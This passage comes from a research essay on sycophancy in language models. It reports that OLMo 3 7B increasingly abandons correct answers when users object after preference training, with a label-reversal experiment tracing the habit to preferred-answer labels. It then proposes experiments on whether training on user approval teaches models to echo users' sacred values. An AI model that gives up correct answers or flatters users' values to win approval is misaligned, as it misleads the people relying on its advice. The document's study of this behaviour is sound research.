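Comparing stages of training can show that a habit grew during preference training without showing why, because that stage introduces new questions, new answers and a new training method along with people's preferences. The timing can also be uncertain. Two studies tested whether OLMo 3 7B, an open model, abandons correct answers when users object. Yang and colleagues found that the rate rose slightly during preference training, from 60.5% to 63.8%. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which used different questions and objections, found that it rose from 12% to 32%.

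Blank and colleagues then ran an experiment that could identify a cause. In part of the training data for OLMo 3, a large Qwen model had written every preferred answer and a small Qwen model every rejected one. The researchers trained the same starting model on these pairs twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels reversed. The model trained on the original labels gave in to users 35% of the time, and the one trained on the reversed labels did so 0.6% of the time. Since the questions and answers were identical, the labels must have caused the difference.

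The training data contained no obvious examples of a model giving in. Only 4% of it was longer conversations, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. The large Qwen model was over 20 times as likely to give in as the small one, and the trained model apparently learned to give in from subtle differences between the two models' answers to unrelated questions. A company therefore couldn't rule out value-matching by searching its data for religious advice. For the same reason, an experiment on approval should use one model to write both answers in every pair.

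An experiment on moral frames could start with an open model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. The researchers would recruit people with different sacred values, identified by asking what they would refuse to trade for money, and have them ask for advice on their own decisions. The model would write two answers to each question, with instructions to vary the values they appeal to, because otherwise nearly all of them might be secular. The researchers would then train several copies of the model on exactly the same pairs, changing only who chooses the preferred answer:

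| Training run | Who chooses the better answer |
|---|---|
| Own approval | The person who asked the question |
| Others' approval | A participant with different values |
| Content only | An expert who sees both answers with the moral language removed |
| Chance | A coin flip |
| Deliberate matching | Software that always picks the answer closer to the user's values |

If the congruence score is higher after training on people's own approval than after training on coin flips, then training on approval caused the model to match values. Comparing the model trained on people's own approval with one trained on others' approval would show whether it matters that the rater is also the recipient. The content-only run would show how much matching arises because the answers with better advice also happen to use the user's values.

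The deliberate-matching run tests whether the method works. If it doesn't raise the congruence score, the training is too weak or the measurement too insensitive, and a null result from the other runs would be weak evidence against an effect. The researchers could also reverse the labels from people's own approval, which should lower the score if the original labels raised it.

Half the training examples in every run could include a memory profile. The researchers could then test whether a model learns to use remembered values only if it has seen profiles during training. The result would matter to companies deciding whether to train on conversations that draw on memory.

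Each kind of run needs several repetitions, because two runs on the same data can turn out differently by chance. With 2,700 answers, the researchers would know quite precisely what one trained model does, but they still wouldn't know whether another run would have produced the same habit. Testing the models at several points during training, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, would show whether value-matching is still growing when training ends.

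Before doing any of this, the researchers could run a cheaper test based on the work of Shapira and colleagues. They would train a reward model on people's own choices and use it to score fixed answers to the care home question, with and without the sentence about prayer. If the sentence doesn't raise the score of the faith-framed answer relative to the plain one, optimizing against that reward model is unlikely to teach matching.

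All of these runs would use small open models and one round of training. A positive result would show that approval can cause the habit, but companies would have to run the same comparison on their own systems to learn how much approval contributes to the habit in those systems.

### Approval, persuasion and regret

A study of users would have to measure separately whether people like advice, whether it changes their minds and whether they are later glad they took it. Researchers could recruit people who expect to make a difficult personal decision within a few weeks. Participants would first say which values they would never trade away and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they lean toward each option.

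An assistant would then write one plain answer to each person's own question. At random, participants would receive the plain answer, the same answer with a sentence that appeals to their own sacred value, or the same answer with a sentence that appeals to another value. The recommendation, facts and alternatives would stay the same. The researchers would measure three things:

- approval: whether the participant presses thumbs-up, and how highly they rate the answer;
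- persuasion: how far their leaning moves toward the recommendation;
- regret: what they did, and how they feel about the decision some months later.

Participants should also say whether the added sentence accurately describes what they believe. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a woman approved of a good reason or a comforting mistake about her church.

Persuasion needs to be measured again after a few weeks. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) points out that a short-lived change in people's moral views is hard to tell from public compliance, in which people go along with what seems expected but privately keep their opinions. Having just read a kind answer, the daughter might say that she now favors the care home, then return to her original view the next morning.

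If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a five-point difference takes about 390 people per group. If a third of participants drop out, the researchers would have to recruit nearly 600 per group. Detecting a shift in leaning of only 2.5 points, which is closer to what persuasion studies usually find, would take about 1,570 per group before allowing for dropout.

The researchers should compare regret between whole groups, including people who ignored the advice. People who follow advice framed in terms of faith may differ from people who follow plain advice, for example by being more certain to begin with, so comparing only the followers would mix those differences with the effect of the framing. Regret also depends on luck. The daughter may regret a sensible move because her father falls ill a month later, but random assignment should make such misfortunes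 about equally common in every group.

If the matching sentence raises ratings without changing decisions or regret, training on thumbs-up would mostly spread a style that people enjoy. If it also raises regret, the same training would reward assistants for advice that people later wish they hadn't taken.
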